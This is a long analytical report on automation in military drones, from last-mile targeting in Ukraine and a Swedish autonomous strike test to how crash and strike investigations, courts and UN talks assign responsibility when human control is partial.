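Terminal guidance is the most widely automated part of a strike. The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of what soldiers call last-mile targeting. It compares the basic technique to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The pilot still has to find and select the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law sells a module that adds last-mile targeting for roughly $70, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

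The function was also available for Operation Spiderweb, the raid on Russian bomber bases. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) cites an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that AI tools were likely critical in training the drones' software. The software could suggest where to strike and guide a drone to its target if the operator's connection failed. This is evidence that the drones had a fallback, but it doesn't show how many attacks depended on it.

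Figures for how well terminal guidance works are much weaker. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that in one brigade his products had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 20 to 80 percent. If that held generally, an army would need 25 drones instead of 100 to get 20 hits. But the results were preliminary and came from the company selling the product, and the brigade may have had unusually good pilots or unusually heavy jamming.

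GZERO Media's older *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* estimated the usual hit rate at 30 to 50 percent and suggested that AI might raise it to 80 percent. That would multiply the number of hits by 1.6 to 2.7, compared with four in Azhnyuk's brigade, and the difference comes entirely from the brigade's lower starting rate. Terminal guidance helps most where jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, and does nothing for a pilot who loses the picture before finding a target. The benefit should vary a lot from one part of the front to another, so a single national figure would not be very informative.

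A hit rate also doesn't show whether the drone hit the right target. If the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, better terminal guidance makes the mistake more likely to kill someone. Improved software can reduce a different error, in which the drone loses the selected target in shadow or among trees. Azhnyuk says his system now recognises the target in these conditions instead of following a patch of pixels.

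Human operators still generally choose the targets of Ukrainian drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that the drones' software could distinguish a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Much of its training data came from cheap analogue cameras. She also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

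The newspaper saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let drones choose their own targets in long-range attacks, because the drones spend too long over Russian cities and civilians. If a person chooses fixed coordinates, the flight is still long, but the drone can't pick a different target on the way.

The case for automating more of the attack is strongest for interceptors, which are drones that chase other drones. The target is a machine, it moves fast, and newer Shaheds manoeuvre to escape. Software on the interceptor could react without waiting for a radio link. But Azhnyuk said that Ukrainian interceptors mostly still relied on FPV pilots and lacked the AI that foreign rivals had.

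Ukrainian forces have also let software time some attacks. An operator using software from the company Swarmer sets the zone, orders the strike and can abort it, while the software determines which drone attacks first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. The Decoder reports more than a hundred such missions, typically with three to eight drones, and tests with up to 25. A planner, a navigator and a pilot do work that used to take nine people.

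Under the US definitions, letting software decide the order and timing would not make this an autonomous weapon, as long as an operator selected the targets. The smaller crew is a more practical concern. If three people have to check eight targets, each target gets less attention than a crew of nine would have given it. And an abort command for the whole group would stop all eight drones even if only one was heading for the wrong place.

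### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a small drone flying over a test range in Sweden detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then dropped explosives on the vehicle, although no person had chosen it as the target. Amir (2026) reported the test in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, published by TechRadar in September. According to the headline, the drone had relied on a human-drawn map.

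According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his report, people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection to the drone but never had to use it.

Scaleout, the Swedish company that supplied the software, had published its own account in February of a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, with no operator in the loop while the drone pursued its target. The software scored every object it detected against criteria people had set for the mission, and chose the one with the highest score to pursue. It kept updating the scores, so a more valuable target that came into view could replace the first one without anyone's approval.

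The two accounts differ in some details. InternetUA identifies the drone as the ALMA, made by the arms company BAE Systems, while Scaleout names the Airolit S1. Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but not an engineering vehicle, and does not mention explosives. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release described a three-day event with about 20 startups and technology firms but left out the strike. The accounts may cover different flights at the same event. Scaleout's first-hand account is good evidence that software chose a target and pursued it, but the evidence for the bombing comes from TechRadar's report.

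"NATO-backed" here refers to support for a company. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new defence companies, selected Scaleout in 2025. This does not mean that NATO ran the test or approved the weapon.

Drones that select their own targets have existed for decades. InternetUA points out that Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. But a drone can detect a radar by its transmissions, and very few civilians have anything that resembles an air-defence radar. Choosing among vehicles by their appearance is harder and puts many more people at risk of being attacked by mistake.

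The Swedish test is little guide to how often such mistakes would happen. Scaleout reports how accurately and quickly the software located objects, but not how many runs it made or how often it ranked the wrong object first. It does say that heavy fog was a challenge for its detection software. A test range also contains few things that the organisers didn't put there, so even a perfect record there would not show what the drone would do in a village with tractors, buses and burnt-out tanks.

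By the Pentagon's definitions, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and the standby pilot probably made it an operator-supervised one. That supervision depended on the link. Scaleout promotes the ability to work without connectivity as the main military advantage, so the pilot could not stop the drone in the conditions where an army would most want to use it.

Azhnyuk had told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was nowhere in sight. The Swedish test supports his first claim. Armies are interested in mass deployment too. In June 2026, swarms programmed by Australian, American and British soldiers identified targets in English woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). But the trial was an experiment in tactics, and attacking the targets would be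 a considerable further step.

### Giving orders from a fighter

Air forces and navies are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly with crewed fighters. The US calls the uncrewed aircraft collaborative combat aircraft. A fighter pilot has no hands free to fly a second aircraft with a stick, so the pilot has to work at the top layer of control, assigning tasks and leaving most of the rest to the uncrewed aircraft.

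The US Navy has tried this with the BQM-177A, a jet drone normally used as a practice target. In a test over the Pacific on 5 August 2025, software turned high-level mission commands into complex manoeuvres, according to UK Defence Journal's *U.S. Navy tests give aerial target AI*. Software from Shield AI lets the aircraft plan routes and carry out manoeuvres without remote input, according to the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2025). Using existing targets let the Navy work on the commands before the new aircraft existed.

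A second demonstration followed on 11 December. The plan was to fly up to two of the aircraft together and study how operators direct several at once. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) calls it a success. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports a similar Air Force demonstration with a real fighter at Edwards Air Force Base, in which a tablet helped an F-35 command an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone.

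Airbus (2026) gives the example of ordering a group of aircraft to find all the surface-to-air missile systems in a defined area. Airbus's own software would divide the work between the aircraft, plan their routes and change the plan as they went. Automatic target recognition would pick out the missile systems.

If the aircraft return a list of positions in response to that order, people still choose what to attack. Changing "find" to "destroy" would let the software choose the target, although the pilot would give the order in much the same way. Scout AI, an American startup, has demonstrated something close to this with ground vehicles and drones. After someone entered a command phrase, the software planned the mission, located the target and destroyed it with an explosive drone, TechSpot reports.

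Other companies have kept a person in the final step. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* describes a test in which the last attack manoeuvre began on the operator's command. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets in Florida in January 2026. Auterion advertised this as the first live-fire strike of its kind by small, expendable drones.

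That operator was on the ground and had nothing else to fly. If a fighter pilot needs 30 seconds to study each target, three requests at once would take a minute and a half, during which the pilot also has to fly and avoid being shot down. Under that pressure, the pilot could easily start approving targets without looking at them properly, much as the Patriot crews in Iraq let mistaken shots go ahead.

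## Who answers for a crash or an unlawful strike?

A fighter pilot who approves a target within two seconds has formally made the decision, but had much less control over it than a commander who watched the video for an hour. Formal approval is normally not enough to hold someone accountable. The person must have had the power to change the outcome, must have known or been able to find out what the system would do, and must have had a duty to act. Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

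The consequences for a crew also vary, from only having to explain itself to an accident board to losing its qualification to fly, facing a court or owing compensation. Each consequence has its own standard, so someone can cause a crash without deserving punishment for it.

### Power, knowledge and duty

A change of flight mode moves the power to act from one person to another, often without moving the knowledge.

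| What is flying the aircraft | Who has the decisive power | What they need to know | How this went wrong, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by hand | Pilot, and whoever set up the controls | What the stick and throttle will do | Nevada: the throttle commanded reverse thrust |
| Autopilot, at the pilot's settings | Pilot | How the automation will use each setting | Grand Forks: the pilots did not know the missed-approach logic |
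| Autopilot, on a stored route | Planner and approving commander | Everything in the plan, including its fallbacks | Edwards: nobody had validated the taxi commands |
| Lost-link logic | Designers, and whoever entered the settings | What happens when the link returns | Kanoya: the throttle lever was at idle |
| Software that selects targets | Designers, and whoever launches the drone | What the software could mistake for a target | A test range has few tractors or buses |

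Even in manual flight, responsibility extends to people who aren't flying the aircraft. In Nevada, they included the technicians who set up the throttle and the colleague who didn't finish checking it. In semi-autonomous flight, much depends on whoever trains the pilots and writes their manuals, because pilots can't be expected to allow for aircraft logic they haven't been taught.

In pre-programmed flight, the planner and the approving commander take on most of the pilot's responsibility. Unit leaders must approve every Global Hawk plan, so they have a clear duty. But a commander may have no practical way to check a plan with hundreds of waypoints and a dozen contingency routes. In that case, the signature identifies who had the duty but is weak evidence of what that person knew about the plan.

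In the British armed forces, senior officers called "duty holders" are personally answerable for the safety of the flying under their command. The Ministry of Defence introduced them after a review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) criticised a system in which nobody was clearly responsible for the risk. The review followed the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

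Naming a duty holder does not give them the information they need, as the loss of WK006 showed. According to The Register, Thales had not told the Army crews or the ministry's airworthiness authority about the cloud limits it applied to its own landings. So the manufacturer knew about those limits, while the authority was responsible for setting safe ones and the crew could stop the landing.

### Do crews absorb the blame?

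*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalls. One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The wings' angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

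French investigators cited the crew's response, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and mentioned much lower down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish attributes this pattern partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover how the pilot and autopilot interact, so if that interaction fails, only the pilot appears to have failed.

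She examines how people perceive blame, especially in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and journalists blamed the computer in their headlines.

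U.S. investigations of drone crashes do not always blame the crew. When a Reaper's engine failed in the Middle East in August 2025, the U.S. Air Force traced the cause to a chafed wire in the fuel control unit. After another engine failure, a crew ditched a Reaper in the sea, and investigators found no crew error or negligence, Task & Purpose reports. After a Global Hawk lost all its data links over Afghanistan in 2011, a board found that the controller had followed the proper procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*.

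These findings are compatible with Elish's argument, because in each case an engine or a link had clearly failed. An accident in which the automation worked as intended is a better test of that argument.

At Kanoya, the board blamed both the crew and the lost uplink, but not the rule for returning control. Its president reasoned that the crew would have landed safely if the uplink had not been lost. By the same test, the rule was also a cause, since the aircraft would probably have kept climbing if it had ignored the lever. The U.S. Air Force report states that the aircraft stalled because it reverted to the pilot's throttle command.

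The board's description of the crew's error is also hard to reconcile with its own evidence. It used a standard Pentagon category, "overlooked caution/warning", which applies when someone accurately perceives and understands a warning but puts a more urgent threat first. Yet the board had concluded from the recordings that the crew did not know the aircraft had entered lost-link logic. The category therefore makes it look as if the crew understood the warning and made a bad decision to set it aside, when they had failed to notice it.

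The board was less critical of people further from the controls. The day before the crash, someone had reported that an antenna on the aircraft was slow to turn towards the ground terminal, causing lost links. The aircraft passed its checks and flew. The squadron was also short of staff, so the pilot was acting as his own operations supervisor. The board found no evidence that maintenance procedures or supervision contributed to the crash.

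Grand Forks fits Elish's description more closely. The board blamed a pilot and an instructor who, as Air Combat Command acknowledges, did not know the missed-approach logic. CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, published by a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, lists the four human factors the board identified: a procedure not followed correctly, an action rushed or delayed, a wrong choice of action, and "pressing" on beyond reasonable limits. All four describe what individuals did, and none addresses why the instructor had never learned the logic.

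That gap in an instructor's knowledge suggests a fault in the training system. CHIRP takes a similar view and argues that future civilian operators will need very thorough training in how such logic works, but it does not suggest simplifying the logic.

In the British inquiry into WK006, by contrast, the Defence Safety Authority called the software's logic flawed, listed it as a cause of the crash and recommended changing it, even though the software had followed its specification. Press coverage in both countries followed the investigators' findings. The Register blamed "poor software design" in its headline, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a pilot and instructor had been "faulted" for the Grand Forks crash.

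A later inquiry, into the crash of Watchkeeper WK043 on 24 March 2017, looked at the demands on the crew. The Defence Safety Authority (2019) found that the crew received 21 warnings, cautions and advisories in the nine minutes before the aircraft lost its data link. They had to look these up in a booklet of 263 double-sided pages. It contained amendments in pen and pencil, and the two crew members' copies did not match. The crew could not act on much of the information it listed under the alerts.

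The aircraft also had no aircrew manual, although the WK006 inquiry had recommended one a few months earlier. Before the flight, the backup side of its main computer had failed a check, and nobody told the maintenance authority. The booklet of known problems did not explain the two fault codes involved. The panel counted the missing explanation and the lack of reporting as contributory factors. It classed the unwieldy cards and the number of alerts as "other factors", a lower grade for things that might cause a future accident.

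The panel addressed its recommendations to particular posts, including the ministry's head of unmanned air systems and a manager at the company that maintained the aircraft. Lieutenant General Felton criticised Thales and the ministry for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper", according to Janes.

So a crew does not inevitably become a moral crumple zone. Whether it does depends largely on whether investigators will call a design a cause when it worked as specified. The format of the inquiry may also matter. The British panels sorted factors into grades and recommended changes, while American accident boards state a cause and leave recommendations to a separate safety investigation.

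### "There was a procedure"

Defenders of the Air Force usually reply that the Kanoya crew knew to push the throttle lever to full power or switch off the ground terminal. Crews went over this before every arrival. The pilot had flown 19 short sorties in the previous 30 days, so he was not out of practice.

This is a good reply because it shows that the crew had a duty, knew the rule and could push a lever forward. It is weaker on whether they knew the rule applied at that moment, and they had only 15 seconds to work that out.

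The procedure is also evidence about the people who bought and designed the aircraft, because crews would have no reason to match the lever to the engine unless someone had realised that a mismatch was dangerous. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the ways of dealing with a known hazard. Removing it by design comes first, and relying on procedures and training is among the last resorts. Someone therefore either decided that crews would manage this hazard from memory or let that happen by default. There may have been good reasons, such as the drawbacks of the alternative rules for returning control, but the published report doesn't discuss them.

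At Grand Forks, the reply applies only to the mission pilot, who was late in following the procedure for cutting the link. It does not apply to the two pilots who took over, because they did not know they needed to start a new route.

The WK006 case counts against the reply, because the approved low-cloud procedure had already removed one layer of protection before the crew went beyond that procedure and selected master override.

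### What a board's opinion is worth in court

A notice near the front of the U.S. Air Force report on the August 2025 crash cites a federal statute, 10 U.S.C. § 2254(d). Under the statute, nobody may use an investigator's opinion on the cause of an accident, or on the factors that contributed to it, as evidence in a civil or criminal proceeding arising from that accident. The opinion also does not count as an admission of liability by the United States or by anyone it refers to.

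The statute applies only to opinions, not facts. In a lawsuit over the Kanoya crash, the court could still consider the log showing the throttle lever at idle, under the ordinary rules of evidence, but not the board president's opinion that the crew's failure caused the crash. The court would have to determine the cause itself. Excluding such opinions protects the pilot, and would protect the manufacturer if a board blamed the software.

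The board also uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. It finds causes "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and doesn't decide whether anyone was negligent. Readers can easily mistake a headline that a board "faulted" a pilot for a legal verdict.

The report can still harm the crew despite the statute. The Air Force says boards preserve evidence partly for use in disciplinary and adverse administrative actions. A reprimand or the loss of a flying qualification is not obviously a "civil or criminal proceeding", so a commander may be free to rely on the board's opinion when imposing either. Neither the Kanoya report nor the Grand Forks press release mentions whether anyone was disciplined.

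A separate safety investigation normally comes first. It aims to prevent another accident, so witnesses can speak under a promise of confidentiality, and the military keeps the analysis from the public and out of disciplinary proceedings. Safety investigators may have criticised the rule for returning control at Kanoya, and the Air Force may have acted on that criticism. Confidentiality encourages candour, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether anyone examined the design.

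Suing the manufacturer is difficult in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not.

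Under that test, a procedure that exposes the crew to blame can also protect the manufacturer. If the Air Force was already teaching crews to match the lever, it knew about the danger, so the manufacturer did not need to warn it. Whether the other two conditions were met would still depend on the contract. *Feres v. United States* (1950) also prevents members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

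Wartime claims are even harder to win. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government, as well as companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the law excludes claims arising from combat. In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*, a dispute over how far this exclusion protects contractors who break their instructions.

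Most of the drone crashes described here hurt nobody, so the main loss fell on the government that owned the aircraft, which can make a claim against a contractor under their contract. But the contractor may also employ some of the crew. U.S. Air Force investigators note that Amentum maintains Reapers and also supplies pilots and sensor operators for launch and recovery. A civilian pilot answers mainly to an employer and is subject to military law only in limited circumstances.

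### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike?

International law can hold the individuals who carried out an unlawful strike criminally liable, hold their commanders liable, and make the state pay compensation.

Individual criminal liability depends on what people intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to direct an attack intentionally at civilians. It is also a crime to attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A pilot who fires at a bus full of civilians, knowing what it is, commits a crime, and so does the commander who orders it. A pilot who honestly mistakes the bus for a troop carrier generally does not, even if the mistake was careless. National military law can fill part of that gap with offences such as dereliction of duty. (The United States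 is not a member of the court and tries its own forces.)

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes committed by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that this doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. A commander could still be directly liable for knowingly launching a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

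Programmers are less directly involved in an unlawful strike, but they could be accomplices if they deliberately write software to attack civilians. Those who test software badly would rarely have the intent that a war crime requires.

A state is still responsible for everything its armed forces do as part of their service, whichever flight mode they used and whether or not any individual is guilty. If the act breaches international law, the state owes reparation. In the airliner case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

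Iran, rather than the families, brought the case that led to that settlement. Victims of drone strikes who sue on their own have little chance of success. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), an appeals court dismissed a claim by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 drone strike, holding that judges could not second-guess the executive's decision to carry out such a strike.

### The responsibility gap

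The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) coined the term "responsibility gap" to describe a problem with machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The operator of an ordinary machine can do this by following the manual, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unfair.

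Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make unexpected choices, and the commander who launched it did not choose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

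One reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that it will sometimes attack the wrong vehicle is responsible even if he can't predict which one, just as a drunk driver is responsible even if he doesn't know whom he will hit. This argument is convincing when the error rate is known and high, but less so when the commander relied in good faith on tests that turned out to be misleading.

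Marcus Schulzke (2013) replied that responsibility can be shared among the people who design a weapon, set its limits and order its use. Military organisations already divide responsibility like this. But each person's share can become very small. If 50 people each make a minor and forgivable mistake, nobody may deserve a serious penalty, even if the result is disastrous.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) questioned whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. People accept that a well-built bridge has a small chance of collapsing, and blame the engineers only if the risk was higher than it should have been. On this view, regulators should set a tolerable risk for autonomous weapons and hold designers and commanders to it. But unlike most people at risk from a bridge, civilians under an enemy's drones don't benefit from what endangers them.

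The lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed a system of "war torts", under which a state would compensate victims of serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. This would give states a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks a person must answer for each death.

The responsibility gap is narrower for current military drones than for the machines Matthias had in mind. The software on WK006 and the Kanoya Reaper did not learn, and its designers could have worked out in advance what it would do, but the people at the controls couldn't predict it. Image-recognition software is closer to the machines he described, since nobody can list every scene it will misread.

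*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for closing the gap. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, any outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

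Neither condition requires a person to have a hand on the controls, and direct control does not guarantee that either is met. At Kanoya, the engine responded exactly to the pilot's lever, but he had set the lever to slow down on the runway, and the aircraft was now in the air and needed power. It therefore failed to track his reasons. The Grand Forks case fails mainly on tracing, because the two pilots did not understand the logic, so the search for a responsible person has to move to the people who trained them or approved the design.

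A one-way drone with fixed coordinates can easily pass the tracing test if a competent commander chose the target. But it fails the tracking test if a school bus stops at the target during the drone's five-hour flight, because it can't respond to the bus. The two conditions are harder to apply in a dispute, because they don't specify how much understanding is enough or how many relevant facts a weapon must be able to recognise.

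### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Human control was not enough to secure accountability for a Reaper strike in Kabul. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and US forces were expecting another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, decided it was carrying explosives, and fired a missile at it in a courtyard. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

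People, not software, chose the car as the target, authorised the attack and fired. The control link to the drone worked. The strike therefore had the kind of human control that critics of autonomous weapons want to preserve.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published an investigation based on security-camera footage and interviews. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said he was fully responsible.

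Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war, but blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss in real time. He recommended placing someone in the strike cell to challenge the team's assumptions.

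In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted recommendations from two senior commanders, including McKenzie, that nobody be punished. The Pentagon's spokesman described a breakdown in process and denied that it amounted to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. The government promised condolence payments to the family.

The crew and commanders could have stopped the strike and had a duty to verify the target, so the argument was about what they knew. They did not know the truth about the target, and it is debatable whether they should have. Said's finding spreads the failure over many people and eight hours. This is much like the problem of shared responsibility that Schulzke's reply runs into, although here no machine was needed to create it.

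The military did discipline 16 people, including a general, for an earlier mistake. In 2015 an AC-130 gunship, with its crew on board, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators again found no deliberate attack on civilians, and none of the 16 faced criminal charges. People made the decisions in both cases, so the difference in discipline can't be due to how much control they had. The Kunduz crew and commanders had broken rules of engagement, which may explain some of it. The military's willingness to punish its own members probably explains some too.

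One benefit of human control in Kabul was that Said could ask people what they had seen and why they had believed it, then recommend a change based on their answers. If software had picked the car, investigators might have found only a score and an image. But no one was penalized, and the explanation came only after journalists had disproved the official account.

### What a record must hold

Most disputes about a drone depend on facts that change within seconds, so the record needs to show which mode was active, who or what selected it, the state of the link in each direction, the warnings on the crew's screens, and the commands.

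| Record | Dispute it can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Did the aircraft interpret a command as the crew expected? | WK006 logged each change in its landing state to a twentieth of a second |
| Who or what selected the mode | Did the crew or the software make the change? | WK006's ground computer logged the master override at 15:45:40 |
| Link state | Could the crew have intervened? | Kanoya's data show when the uplink failed and returned |
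| Displayed warnings | Did the crew have the information? | Kanoya's station showed a red "uplink-LOST" message |
| Commands sent, received and carried out | Did an order fail, or did nobody give it? | In the 2017 Reaper crash, the station displayed a transmission that the aircraft never stored |

The position of the controls also matters, since a lever can have no effect for 15 seconds and then cause a crash. So does who is in charge. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Watchkeeper Systems Handover Certificate* (2025) is a form for transferring responsibility for the ground station and aircraft between commanders and recording the equipment's status at handover.

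Investigators of drone crashes have an advantage because the cockpit is on the ground and survives. For WK006, they had voice recordings from the ground station, including the whole recovery, as well as logs from the ground computer and the aircraft. For the Kanoya crash, they had data logs, voice transcripts and witness testimony. But if the link fails, only the aircraft records what it does next, and that record may be lost at sea. Investigators could not determine a clear cause for the 2011 Global Hawk crash, and they had few clues to why the ditched Reaper's engine had failed because wreckage was not recovered.

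Even good logs can fail to show what caused a fault, as happened with the workstation lockup at Grand Forks. Paper records can also contradict each other. WK043's software log did not match the list of fitted parts, so the panel had to reconstruct the aircraft's configuration from archived maintenance forms.

Investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to interpret the data. The WK006 panel began with an analysis by Elbit, which owned the landing software's specification, and checked that analysis against the recorded events. The panel could read the full specification only under the supervision of Thales and the maintenance company. It was satisfied that it had all it needed, and it found the software at fault. But a company whose design is in question should not control investigators' access to the specification.

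The Air Force is slow to publish accident findings. It appointed the Kanoya board nine months after the crash and published the board's findings on 15 August 2025, almost two years after the crash, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025). The Grand Forks findings took eight and a half months. Sometimes the public first learns of an accident from the report. The Air Force did not disclose the September 2023 loss of a Reaper in the Middle East until a board had blamed an inexperienced pilot and an overbearing supervisor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Task & Purpose found that the August 2025 crash was also unknown to the public until the accident report appeared.

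Records of strikes are much harder to obtain than records of crashes. American accident boards must prepare a public report, while the military normally classifies its investigations of strikes. An American drone crash that hurts no one is therefore more likely to get a detailed public report than a strike that kills civilians. The New York Times had to sue for the video of the Kabul strike, which it received in January 2022. A year later it obtained 66 partly censored pages of the military's first investigation, which showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike.

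A strike record should also show who selected the target, what they could see, who authorised the attack, which software version was running, and when it became too late to abort. This is difficult with small attack drones because the explosion destroys the drone's memory and, with terminal guidance, the most disputed seconds may come after jamming has cut the video. The ground station could still save the last image received before the link failed, marked with the object the pilot selected. This would show whether the pilot chose the wrong target, but not whether the tracker later switched to another one.

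### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine.

A group of government experts has since worked on a draft known as the "rolling text". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase could cover anything from approving each target to limiting where and for how long a weapon may search. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

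The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has become a second forum. In November 2025 its committee on disarmament voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling for progress towards a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against it. A treaty without them would still put pressure on other countries and arms companies, but would not bind two of the main developers of military drones.

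The experts' mandate lasted until the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. A protocol adopted there could not be in force by December, because a new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound by it. For now, responsibility for an autonomous strike depends on the existing laws of war and on each country's rules, such as the Pentagon's directive.
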